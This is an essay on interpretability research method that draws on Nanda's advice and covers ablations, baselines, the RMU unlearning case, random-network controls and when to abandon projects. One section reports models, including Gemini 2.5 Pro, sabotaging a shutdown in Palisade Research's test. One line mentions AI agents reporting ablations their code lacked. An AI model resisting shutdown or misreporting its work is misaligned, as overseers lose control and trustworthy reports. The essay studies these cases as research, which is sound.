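She could train a linear probe to read the topic from the marker. She thinks this would succeed with a probability of 0.9 if her favourite is true, 0.6 if the artefact is to blame, and 0.5 otherwise. If it succeeds, the probability of her favourite becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

Or she could copy the marker's activations from a cooking prompt into a law prompt and see whether the reply turns to cooking. She gives this the same 0.9 under her favourite, but only 0.1 under the artefact and 0.3 otherwise. A success would now give

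(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.64

Her favourite predicts success equally strongly in both cases. The second experiment is more informative only because the other explanations predict failure.

| Experiment | Chance of success beforehand | Favourite after a success | Favourite after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Copying activations | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

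The weaker experiment is also more likely to succeed. A researcher who picks experiments by how often they succeed will therefore tend to pick uninformative ones, and may accumulate many successes without learning much. She would need three successful probe experiments to get slightly more evidence than one successful copying experiment provides, assuming the three are independent. If she uses the same prompts each time, the experiments all share the same flaw and the repeats add very little.

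Nanda's lesson from this kind of reasoning is to ask whether each result was more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Researchers can be tempted to ask only whether their favourite hypothesis predicted it.

The five-minute list is also useful for finding ways the idea could be false. Nanda also suggests imagining an obnoxious sceptic who believes none of it, or asking a language model for harsh criticism while pretending that someone else had the idea, because models tend to flatter. He doubts this last trick will work but thinks it might help. For side claims that are unimportant or very plausible to begin with, he thinks a shallow check may be enough.

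### Guarding against self-deception

Nanda also makes a habit of looking at randomly chosen examples, because researchers easily pick the most striking ones without meaning to. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, since one good example proves those. During a weekend project on Othello-GPT, he worked out what a neuron did from the 30 moves on which it was most active. That was a sensible way to get an idea, but it couldn't show what the neuron did on other moves.

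Researchers compare a new method with baselines to avoid giving it credit for something a simpler method could do. Nanda often sees people show that a technique gets decent results without showing that it beats the alternatives. For example, someone who wants others to use a steering vector needs to show that it works better than changing the model's instructions. The comparison is worthless if the researcher spends a week tuning the new method and five minutes on the baseline. He suggests checking that the baseline does as well as it did in earlier papers.

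A method with many parts can work for a reason its inventor hasn't noticed. Researchers can find out which parts matter by removing one at a time and checking whether the method still works, which they call an ablation.

Nanda also recommends keeping track of which results came before the claim and which came after. Anyone who makes enough plots will find a pattern in some of them, and researchers can't test a hypothesis with the same pattern that suggested it. Recording predictions before running the experiment makes this harder to forget. Statisticians have long separated exploratory from confirmatory work in this way, but Nanda asks only for an informal version.

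Nanda's last habit is to test the dull explanations first. A researcher might discover that the first layer's neurons are crucial to the prompt she is studying and start building a theory about that prompt, when those neurons are actually crucial to every prompt. She could have found this out by running the same test on a few unrelated prompts. Nanda says that one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is a simple, boring explanation that nobody tested.

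He is especially suspicious of exciting results, because most true results aren't exciting and a fair number of false ones are. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 90% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones. A positive result raises the probability of a dull hypothesis from 50% to about 82%, but it raises a startling one from 10% to only about 33%, so the startling one is still probably false.

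### The case of the random vector

Nanda's example of why ablations matter comes from unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. To measure hazardous knowledge, they wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that knows none of the answers should score about 25%.

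Their first method, CUT, was published in March 2024. It used steering vectors to push the model's activations on hazardous text in a direction they described as novice-like. CUT reduced hazardous knowledge while preserving most of the model's other abilities, and did so better than three rival methods, which the team had also tuned. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the model had a direction for expertise and that CUT worked by moving activations along it.

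The team then ran more ablations and found that the method worked just as well when they replaced the novice direction with a random vector of the same length. They concluded that the direction didn't matter, and that the method worked by making the activations very large, which made them hard for later layers to process. They therefore simplified the method and renamed it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. They made the change on 23 April 2024, according to the project's notes, reposted by Ecosyste.ms.

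The revised method trains the model to minimise

average of ‖h′(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over harmless text

h(t) is the original model's activation for a token t in one chosen layer, and h′(t) is the changed model's. The random vector u has length 1 and stays fixed during training. The constant c sets how large the activations should become, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

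Nanda gets the main point right but credits follow-up work with finding the mistake. According to the revised paper, Li, Pan and colleagues found it themselves and corrected it within weeks. RMU is the name of the corrected method, so RMU never depended on the meaningful vector.

The case also shows why baselines can't replace ablations. The team had compared CUT fairly with tuned rivals and CUT had performed better, but that comparison tested whether the whole method worked. Only swapping out the vector could test the explanation of why it worked. The correction changes very little for a company that simply wants a safer model, but it matters to interpretability researchers because the explanation that proved wrong was the part that interested them.

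However, the team drew every entry of the random vector u from between 0 and 1, so all the entries are positive. Two long vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This similarity doesn't restore the case for the novice direction, because none of the random vectors has anything to do with novices. But anyone claiming that any direction would work should also test vectors with both positive and negative entries.

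Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) later tried to explain why a random target works. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* showed mathematically that it lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. This fits one of the earlier results better than the novice story does. When Li, Pan and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would extract dangerous answers from an unlearned model, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, whereas a novice would more likely have given a coherent wrong answer.

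*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, suggests a further reason. RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards a single point. If they all reach it, they can't carry any information about which token should come next, wherever that point is.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. This is his impression from reading many papers, and he offers no count to support it. Some recent studies have tested the narrower question of whether standard interpretability methods give convincing results when there is nothing to find.

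*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. It had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

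The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and looked for components of its activations that correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. They deliberately used the usual threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple comparisons, and several components passed. At that threshold, 100 tests of noise should produce about five false positives. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment to some extent, even on sentences it hadn't seen.

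Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. A harder problem is that some methods clearly beat chance on a trained network but do about as well on a random one. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can presumably learn to react to a word like "terrible" even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a result with what the same method finds in a randomised copy of the network. For probes, they report that this eliminates some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

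In their paper on Othello-GPT, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared their probe on the trained model with a linear probe on an untrained network. The first classified 99.6% of squares correctly and the second only 34.4%. This difference is a large part of why their result is convincing.

Sparse autoencoders did worse in a bigger test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained version with three random ones:

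- the model as it was before any training
- a version in which random noise replaced every weight, with the same average and spread as the trained weights
- the same again, but with the trained model's original vectors for individual words left in place

They also included a control that should fail. They used the trained model but replaced each incoming word with fresh noise every time it occurred, so the model never received the same input for a word twice.

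The scores come from 100 components picked at random from each autoencoder. A second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described what each component seemed to detect, based on text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether markings on other pieces of text correctly showed where the component was active. Researchers usually consider a component interpretable if the model judges these markings accurately.

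The control scored close to chance, as expected, but in many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. This is unfortunate because people most want to understand the larger models.

The autoencoders may still have found something real. Heap and colleagues point out that even a random network does something with its input, such as preserving structure already in the language, and an autoencoder may describe that correctly. The problem is using a high score as evidence that the model has learned a concept.

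One measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. In the random models, components at every depth tended to respond to a single token or a handful of them. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Earlier studies by others had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in very small language models and in models of chess, so the problem doesn't affect every setting equally.

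Causal methods can also mislead. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple true-or-false functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such exhaustive tests find many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

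Even after ruling out chance, a researcher may have only one of several explanations that fit equally well. This problem differs from the salmon's, and comparing with a random network doesn't fully solve it. More varied interventions can help, because two explanations that fit every test so far may predict different results on the next one. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, adds that an explanation can look better than it is if researchers validate it only on the kind of data that produced it. Avoiding this with the marker hypothesis would mean testing the summary on new subjects and prompt styles.

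These studies show that some common kinds of evidence are much weaker than they look, and that using a randomised copy of the model is often an easy way to check. None of them measures what share of published findings is wrong, so they don't confirm Nanda's figure of one half.

### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

A short investigation from 2025 shows the whole process on a small scale. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had built a test in which a model working through a series of tasks learns that its computer is about to shut down. The model has instructions to allow the shutdown. Some models sabotaged it anyway, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

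Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda, both at Google DeepMind, wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro did this. They began by reading its chain of thought, where the model seemed to treat the tasks as its main goal and the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing them. This suggested a more mundane hypothesis than self-preservation, that the instructions conflicted and the model was confused about which took priority.

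Both hypotheses predict that the model will sometimes resist shutdown under the original prompt, so repeating that test would not have distinguished between them. If the model resists because it is confused about which instruction takes priority, it should comply once the prompt makes this clear, but if it is trying to survive, it should go on resisting. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the prompt to make clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the tasks, and Gemini complied.

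The chain of thought gave the researchers the idea, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, since a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what produced its answer. The new prompt tested the idea separately, and the result could have counted against it. A model with a weak preference for staying on might have given way to such a firm instruction, so the experiment can't exclude every form of self-preservation. But it shows that the resistance in this test was too weak to withstand a clear order and can be explained without a survival instinct.

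## What does distillation require besides writing?

Distillation begins once a researcher is fairly convinced that a hypothesis is true or false. Nanda asks her to compress the project into a few claims, then build a case for each that would persuade a sceptic, and finally communicate the work. The first two steps often take new experiments, and sometimes the researcher finds out that she was wrong, which is why he treats distillation as part of the research. He doesn't much mind whether it ends in a paper or a blog post, as long as the evidence is strong enough to inform someone's opinion.

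Many people in AI safety use "distillation" differently from Nanda. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *Distillation & Pedagogy* defines it as making a complex subject easier to understand, and quotes Olah and Carter's *Research Debt* (2017). In that essay, Olah and Carter argue that a field accumulates research debt when its researchers publish ideas without digesting them, because every newcomer then has to digest them again. Distillers reduce this debt by finding better explanations, notation and diagrams for existing ideas, which they needn't have discovered themselves. A distiller in Nanda's sense is working on her own new findings, and has to establish that they are true as well as explain them.

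### Compressing the work into claims

A finished project usually leaves a mess of results, confusions and loose ends. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) tells researchers to distill this into one to three specific claims, ideally with one to three key experiments for each. He argues that readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, so if an author doesn't choose what to drop, readers may forget the most important part. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026), a security researcher who studies machine learning, allows only one idea per paper, which he writes down well before he starts drafting.

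Nanda suggests finding the claims by describing the project aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back, or by planning a talk about it. A language model can also summarise the research notes. Each time, the researcher looks for what the summary left out or got wrong.

The researcher also has to decide how strong each claim should be. A single example can prove that something exists, but she needs evidence from a wide range of contexts to say that it generally happens. Nanda also lists claims that something is always true, but only for completeness, because he has never seen a convincing guarantee in deep learning.

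He then wants her to ask whether the claim could be false even if the evidence is correct. This happened to him in a project on small networks. Before his team had its key evidence, he predicted which algorithm a network would follow, and he felt very confident. Follow-up work found that the network was doing something else, which involved the same branch of mathematics. Predicting this in advance had protected him from fitting a story to the results, but not from a rival explanation that made similar predictions.

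### Why the standard rises

Nanda sets a higher standard for distillation than for the understanding stage because the reader is more sceptical than the author and hasn't seen most of what convinced her. To separate these two effects, suppose a researcher starts out thinking a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false. She then makes five independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, so she is now 97% sure the hypothesis is true.

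A sceptical reader might start with odds of 1:9 for the hypothesis. If the researcher shows him only one of the five observations, his odds rise to 2:9, or 18%. If she shows him all five, they rise to 32:9, or 78%, so he is still less sure than she is with the same evidence. A single experiment whose result is 40 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false would take him to 82%. Nanda accordingly prefers one really compelling experiment to many mediocre ones.

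Her own 97% may also be too high. She collected the observations over several months and may have forgotten some that pointed the other way. The observations also may not be independent. Nanda's test is to ask how well she could have predicted the second result from the first.

The hypothesis about the end-of-turn marker illustrates the higher standard. Suppose a researcher wrote 20 pairs of prompts on different subjects and copied the marker's activations from one prompt in each pair into the other. In 14 pairs, the reply changed to the other prompt's subject. Together with a successful probe and weeks of studying the model, this could reasonably convince her that the model uses a summary stored at the marker, but a reader who hadn't worked on the model would have more questions.

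| What convinced her | What a sceptic would ask | What she should add |
|---|---|---|
| The reply changed subject in 14 of 20 pairs | Did she choose prompts that happened to work? | Several hundred pairs, drawn at random from a public collection |
| She read the replies and judged their subject | Did she see what she hoped to see? | Ratings from people who don't know which replies come from altered runs |
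| Copying worked at layer 20 | How many layers did she try first? | Results for every layer, including the failures |
| Copying from other places seemed to do little | How carefully did she check? | The same test on ordinary words, in the same prompts |
| It worked in her favourite model | Is that model unusual? | Tests on other models, or a claim about this one only |

With 14 successes in 20, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 48% to 85%. The true rate could be below half, so she can't safely say that copying the activations "usually" changes the subject. If it worked in 280 of 400 random pairs, the interval would be about 65% to 74%, and she could safely say "usually". Carlini has several times put in hours of extra work just to strengthen a "sometimes" to a "usually".

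Trying many layers raises the same problem as the dead salmon study. Nanda is sceptical of any exploratory result with a p-value above 0.001. He cites Gordon and colleagues (2021), who report on 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or below replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. These rates may not apply to interpretability, where formal tests are rarer.

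Nanda also suggests running a more decisive version of a key experiment if time allows, perhaps with more models or more varied data.

He also wants her to check at least three quarters of her existing experiments that are worth mentioning, and ideally all of them. For the critical ones, he recommends rewriting the code from scratch or getting the same evidence in a somewhat different way. If an AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand in case it contains a silly bug. Such a bug can produce a plausible number, and a researcher who never read the code has no particular reason to doubt it. Tan has also found AI agents reporting ablations that their code didn't contain. Mistakes that were tolerable during exploration matter more now, because other people may build on what she publishes.

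Nanda gave the advice about rewriting by hand in September 2025, and coding models have improved a lot since. A second model working only from a description of the experiment might now catch many of the same bugs, but it wouldn't help if the description were wrong.

### Writing as a test

Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. Olah and Carter similarly say that if we can't explain someone else's idea well, we often don't understand it as well as we could.

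Writing also forces the researcher to make her claim precise. While she is working, she can think of her result loosely as "the marker stores what the prompt is about". In a draft, she has to say which prompts, which models and what "about" means. She may then notice that she has only tested the subject of a prompt, not its tone or what the user wanted, and can either test those too or narrow her claim.

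Nanda's procedure exposes such gaps before the researcher has written much. She expands her short list of claims into an outline, gathers the main results and drafts the figures. Before writing full prose, she asks whether the results convincingly support the claims and what is missing. Nanda also wants her to get feedback at every step, since a mentor can judge an outline much faster than eight dense pages. Someone new to the project may be confused by a step that the researcher has taken for granted for months, and the researcher may then find that she never tested it.

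All this takes time, so Nanda typically tells the researchers he supervises to switch to distillation a month before a conference deadline. Many of them are in MATS, a mentoring programme where they work in pairs to produce a paper. Nanda's *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025) advertised a 12-week main research phase, so a month would be a third of it, although participants can often stay longer to finish. A pair who discover that they need another control can still run it with four weeks left, but with four days left they can only weaken the claim or submit it without the control.

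### Starting too late, and aiming at a conference too soon

Nanda finds that many people treat the write-up as an annoyance and leave it until the last minute. But he also warns against planning a project around getting a paper into a conference. People who do this may choose a question because it will look good, or collect evidence that reviewers like instead of evidence that would establish the truth. For example, reading a few dozen of a model's answers may be the best way to check a claim, but a researcher worried about looking unscientific might instead use a benchmark score that tests the claim less directly.

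He thinks peer review is a poor way to find the truth. As evidence, he cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which gave some of its 2021 submissions to two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions. Carlini likewise tells people not to go into research to write a conference paper, and thinks reviewers are more likely to accept a marginal, boring paper than an interesting one.

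Researchers can heed both warnings by starting the write-up early and thinking about the reviewers late. Nanda generally has his mentees spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then work out near the end how to make it conference-friendly. If these changes make the paper noticeably worse, they can undo them in the version they post publicly.

This is easier for him than for them. He acknowledges that he is in a fortunate position and that a first paper at a top conference can really help a career. He also says in his call for applicants that the typical participant publishes at least one such paper, so they very likely think about reviewers from the first week.

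### Going back, or finishing with a negative result

If a control is missing, the researcher can often just run it without returning to an earlier stage. She may have to go back if the result undermines her hypothesis. For example, if copying activations from ordinary words changed the subject of the reply as often as copying them from the marker, the marker would not be special. She would have to return to the understanding stage with a new hypothesis, or to exploration if she had none. Nanda considers this normal, and worries more about researchers who ignore results that don't fit because they want a good story.

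A project can also end with the hypothesis refuted. Nanda values a well-analysed negative result much more than a poorly supported positive one, and judges novelty by whether a result should change what people believe. But he also points out that projects fail through incompetence and bad luck. A researcher who reports that a method didn't work therefore has to show that she tested it fairly.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing. They reasoned that if an autoencoder's components match meaningful concepts, probes built on them should do especially well when the training data is poor. They tested this on 113 datasets, with very few examples, lopsided classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. To measure what the autoencoders added, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on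 validation data, then picked again with the autoencoder probes included, and compared the two choices on test data. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe several results that had looked promising. Their autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes in 19.6% of cases when they combined information from a whole text, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes read only the last token, and the figure dropped to 8.7% against a baseline that could also use the whole text. Another apparent success, on very noisy data, came from comparing the best scores on the test data. When the researchers had to choose a method before seeing those scores, they couldn't reliably tell which would perform better.

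Kantamneni and colleagues had wanted the autoencoders to succeed and were discouraged when they did not, but came to see a rigorous negative result as a contribution. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their claim covers only current autoencoders used for probing, and they say autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

A negative result can be shared without writing a paper. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released one as informal notes because they didn't consider it a good fit for a paper. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including some disguised by tricks absent from the training data. Simple linear probes did this almost perfectly, and probes built on autoencoder components did distinctly worse. The team suspected that the autoencoders had been trained on too little real chat, but further training on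 chat data closed only about half the gap. They also disclosed that the comparison slightly favoured the linear probes, because they had used the autoencoders to find and remove flaws in the dataset.

Smith and colleagues then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. They wrote that their own result wouldn't have been enough reason to do so, but other groups, including Kantamneni and colleagues, had reported similar failures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took these failures as a reason to test autoencoders on artificial data where the true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

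These negative results were worth writing up partly because so many people had invested in autoencoders. Few people have a stake in where a chat model stores its summary of a prompt, so a negative result on that question might deserve only a short post. Similarly, Carlini drops even a project that is working if the result won't matter much, perhaps after turning it into a workshop paper or a blog post.

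## How do researchers decide when to move on, go back or give up?

Suppose a researcher has spent three days looking for where a chat model stores a summary of its prompt. She has a few odd results and one idea that might explain them. She could start testing the idea, keep exploring, try a different method, or choose another problem.

Published advice tends to treat several separate decisions as one. Nanda uses "pivot" both for changing methods and for changing projects, and his second post mentions going back to exploration almost immediately alongside pivoting. Whether a researcher should advance to the next stage depends on whether she has what that stage requires. She should return to an earlier stage if she finds she lacks something she thought she had. Whether to drop an approach, or the whole project, depends largely on what else she could do with the time.

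A researcher who confuses these decisions can give up too much. After two bad days, she may only need another method, and a problem is often still worth studying after a hypothesis about it is refuted.

### Advancing to the next stage

Nanda doesn't want researchers to leave the exploration stage as soon as they have a plausible hypothesis. He suggests they first ask whether a few more experiments would give them more surface area on the problem.

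He sets no threshold for how many anomalies or rival explanations may remain. Most models produce more oddities than one project can explain, so a researcher who waited to explain them all would never move on. She should keep investigating the anomalies that would be surprising if her hypothesis were true. For example, if she thinks the end-of-turn marker stores a summary, she should worry about prompts where the later layers don't seem to use the marker. If she finds a strange neuron elsewhere in the model, she can note it in her research log and move on.

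It is a good sign when a hypothesis explains an oddity that predates it. Nanda's idea that Othello-GPT stores pieces as "mine" and "theirs" also explained why some attention heads attended only to every other move.

A reasonable minimum is that the researcher can name one rival explanation and describe a result that would favour it over her own. If she can't, her next experiment will probably test only whether her own explanation predicted the result.

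How long researchers should explore also depends on how much work the next test takes and how much they would learn if it failed. Acting on little evidence therefore suited Nanda's quick probe of Othello-GPT better than Maar's large experiment. One plausible hypothesis may be enough for an afternoon's test, but a researcher about to spend a month collecting data should first try harder to think of others.

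Researchers need conviction, not just a hypothesis, to move from understanding to distillation. Nanda recommends keeping a running document of what one believes to be true, with the experiments and results behind each belief. He also recommends doubting an exciting result until one has tried hard to disprove it and run out of ideas. Beginners may run out of ideas in five minutes, so it is a better sign if someone else has run out too. A conference deadline may force researchers to move on before they are convinced.

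### Going back

A result usually prompts the researcher to return to an earlier stage, and Nanda sets no time limit for doing so. If a control fails, for example, she goes back to testing if she has another hypothesis and to exploring if she has none. If she finds that the question was uninteresting, perhaps because an earlier paper answered it, she needs a new problem.

A researcher who goes back to an earlier stage keeps most of what she has gained, though it can feel like losing weeks of work. She still has her code, her familiarity with the problem and the knowledge that one explanation is wrong. She loses more if she notices the error late, because she may have built further experiments on the bad hypothesis.

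### The published time limits

Deciding from the evidence when to give up is harder, because a run of empty results never proves that there is nothing to find. Nanda's guide for newcomers therefore suggests numerical limits, as does *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from the Google DeepMind team he leads. The team recommends fixing the length of exploration in advance, or time-boxing it. When the time is up, the researcher looks for a proxy task, an objective test of her insights.

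| Audience | Limit | What to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners on mini-projects of one to five days | Two hours without learning anything | The approach |
| Beginners on mini-projects | Two or three approaches that were dead ends | The problem |
| Learners working towards full projects | Five hours without learning anything new | Probably the approach |
| Learners working towards full projects | Two days without learning anything new | Possibly the project, after serious thought |
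| Learners working towards full projects | The end of each one- or two-week sprint | The project, unless it seems truly promising |
| Google DeepMind's own team | Two weeks without good signs that a direction is working | The direction |
| Anyone exploring who has found no proxy task | The end of the time-box, plus at most one extension of fixed length | The approach or project |

The two-hour and two-week limits for changing course don't conflict, because they measure different things. The limits in hours and days start again whenever the researcher learns something, while a sprint ends on a fixed date. Someone who learns a little every hour for two weeks would never reach the short limits, but she could still have nothing worth telling anyone, and she should reconsider when the sprint ends.

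Longer pieces of work also have longer limits. In a one-day project, two hours is about a quarter of the time available. In a sprint of one or two working weeks, five hours is between 6% and 12% of it. A single project can have all of these limits. The researcher may change methods several times within a sprint and decide about the project only at the end.

Time limits apply to exploration and to projects as a whole, and make less sense for a test already under way. Having learned nothing after five hours is not a good reason to abandon a three-day training run. Google DeepMind says that the right length depends on the cost of the experiments and the number of people involved, and calls its own two-week target aggressive.

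Neither Nanda nor his team offers evidence for these numbers, and ten hours might work as well as five. The limits may be useful mainly because they force a decision at a set time. Nanda thinks choosing what to do and doing it are different mental modes that researchers should keep separate. He suggests checking at least once a day that the current work is still the top priority, with a longer review every week. He also writes down goals for the whole project (which may take months), the current part of it, and the next few days. Between reviews, researchers can work without constantly wondering whether they should be doing something else.

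Nanda tells learners to end a sprint with an hour or two of post-mortem, going over what they learned and what they would do differently before deciding whether to continue. Google DeepMind recommends talking to someone outside the project at the end of a time-box. An outsider hasn't spent two weeks getting attached to the idea. The team also tries to step back every few days during exploration and ask what the big idea is.

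Some people need the opposite advice because they switch too often. Nanda warns that switching has drawbacks, and that a researcher who switches all the time will learn nothing. He also tells beginners not to move between ideas so quickly that they never practise getting unstuck. Someone with this habit might do better to set a minimum time for each approach, such as two hours.

### The reasoning behind failing fast

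Nanda recommends the blog post *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), in which the machine-learning researcher Steinhardt argues more formally for finding failures early. Steinhardt considers a project with several steps, all of which must succeed. He used to begin with the easiest steps. Often he would finish them, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard one and have to throw most of the work away.

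Starting with the hardest step isn't quite right either, because a step can be hard in different ways. A long calculation may be tedious but almost certain to work, while a quick experiment may be very likely to fail. Steinhardt recommends ordering steps by how informative they are per unit time. If a step takes time T and succeeds with probability p, he measures this by its failure rate

λ = ln(1/p) / T

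and puts the step with the highest rate first. The formula comes from assuming that a failure is equally likely to show itself at any moment of the work. The chance of getting through the whole step without one is then e^(−λT), and setting this equal to p gives the rate.

Suppose a researcher wants to build a probe that detects a type of harmful request. In step A, she checks whether the model's activations contain the information the probe needs, which takes a week and succeeds half the time. In step B, she collects and labels a large set of realistic requests, which takes four weeks and succeeds 80% of the time. The failure rate is ln(2)/1, or about 0.69 per week, for step A and ln(1.25)/4, or about 0.06 per week, for step B, so Steinhardt would do A first.

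The saving is easy to work out under the simpler assumption that she discovers a failure only at the end of a step. The expected time is

A first: 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 weeks

B first: 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 weeks

If she starts with A, she spends a week on it and has a 50% chance of needing to spend another four on B. If she starts with B, she always spends those four weeks. The project has a 40% chance of success either way, so the order affects only how long the failures take. If she could keep starting similar projects until one succeeded, she would need 7.5 weeks on average with A first and 12 with B first.

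When failures appear only at the end of a step, the exact quantity to compare is the chance of failure divided by the time, or (1 − p)/T. This is 50% per week for A and 5% for B. Sorting the steps by this ratio, from highest to lowest, always gives the shortest expected time if their outcomes are independent, because swapping two neighbouring steps that are out of order saves time and doesn't affect later steps. Steinhardt thinks this version becomes impractical with many steps because one would have to compare every possible order, but sorting makes that comparison unnecessary.

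The two assumptions can lead to different answers when neither step is clearly the better one to start with. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, starting with the easy task saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting with the hard one. If failures can appear at any time, starting with the hard task is slightly better, because a four-hour task that is going to fail will usually show signs of it before the four hours are up.

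Researchers can't always choose the order of their steps. A researcher training a probe, for example, may need labelled requests before she can start. Steinhardt suggests getting information about a step without completing it, which he calls de-risking. When he needs a large dataset, he first downloads a few thousand examples and reads some of them. Similarly, the researcher could label 50 requests and see whether even a crude probe does better than chance.

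Another of his methods is to cheat. If one part of a system is hard to build, the researcher can temporarily replace it with something that looks up the right answers, then measure how well the rest performs. If the system does badly even with perfect answers from that part, there is no point in building the part.

Steinhardt says that he made little progress for more than a year before he adopted this approach, and that he then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that he had made other changes too.

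### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assigns no value to partial results. If the researcher with the probe labels her data first, she has an 80% chance of finishing the dataset, compared with 40% if she does A first. Labeling first takes 1.8 weeks longer on average, which could be worthwhile if other people would use the dataset.

It also leaves out what the researcher learns along the way. A beginner may learn more from a failed step than from an easy success, and reading several hundred harmful requests might suggest a better project. During exploration, researchers often find their question through a failure. When Nanda explored Othello-GPT, he had no list of necessary steps to sort.

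The probabilities are also guesses. Steinhardt says he made up the numbers in his examples, and in practice he sorts tasks into rough categories of likelihood. The imprecision hardly matters in the worked case, because A's failure rate is about 12 times B's. If the rates were closer, the researcher might as well start with whichever step she finds more interesting.

A step can fail even when the idea behind it is sound. Steinhardt points out that someone who tries an approach once may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. He therefore asks why each attempt failed, hoping to rule out every similar attempt at once. He doesn't consider an approach ruled out just because he has lost motivation or senses that it probably won't work. When he feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic.

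His standard is much stricter than Nanda's five-hour limit, which doesn't require the researcher to explain the failure. The two are compatible if she uses the limit only to decide how to spend her next day. After five fruitless hours she may sensibly try something else, but she should record that two versions of the method failed, with her best guess at the reason. If she writes that the method doesn't work, she may never return to it, and anyone who reads her notes may avoid it too.

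Steinhardt's argument is also about the order in which to do the work. It supports testing a project's riskiest assumption in the first week, but doesn't show that a researcher who has found nothing after two weeks should stop.

### Does early stopping prevent deep discoveries?

The first comment on Google DeepMind's post was by Richard, apparently the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. He was sceptical of choosing research by its expected impact, the researcher's comparative advantage, or whether it would pay off within ten years. He expected such reasoning to steer people away from important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

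He was objecting to planning by impact and didn't mention two-week limits. But his objection seems to apply more strongly to those limits, because a theory that nobody can justify ten years ahead may well show no promise after two weeks.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, however, because people remember the open-ended projects that worked. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, and he might have benefited from a fixed time limit. To judge whether following curiosity works, we would also have to count the researchers who did so for years and found nothing.

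David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, makes a related case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), which he wrote in response to the DeepMind post at a workshop. He tells how Galileo improved the telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by spotting distant ships, then pointed it at the sky with no practical purpose. When a reader objected that Galileo had been pursuing the great questions of his time, Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and edited his own post to add context.

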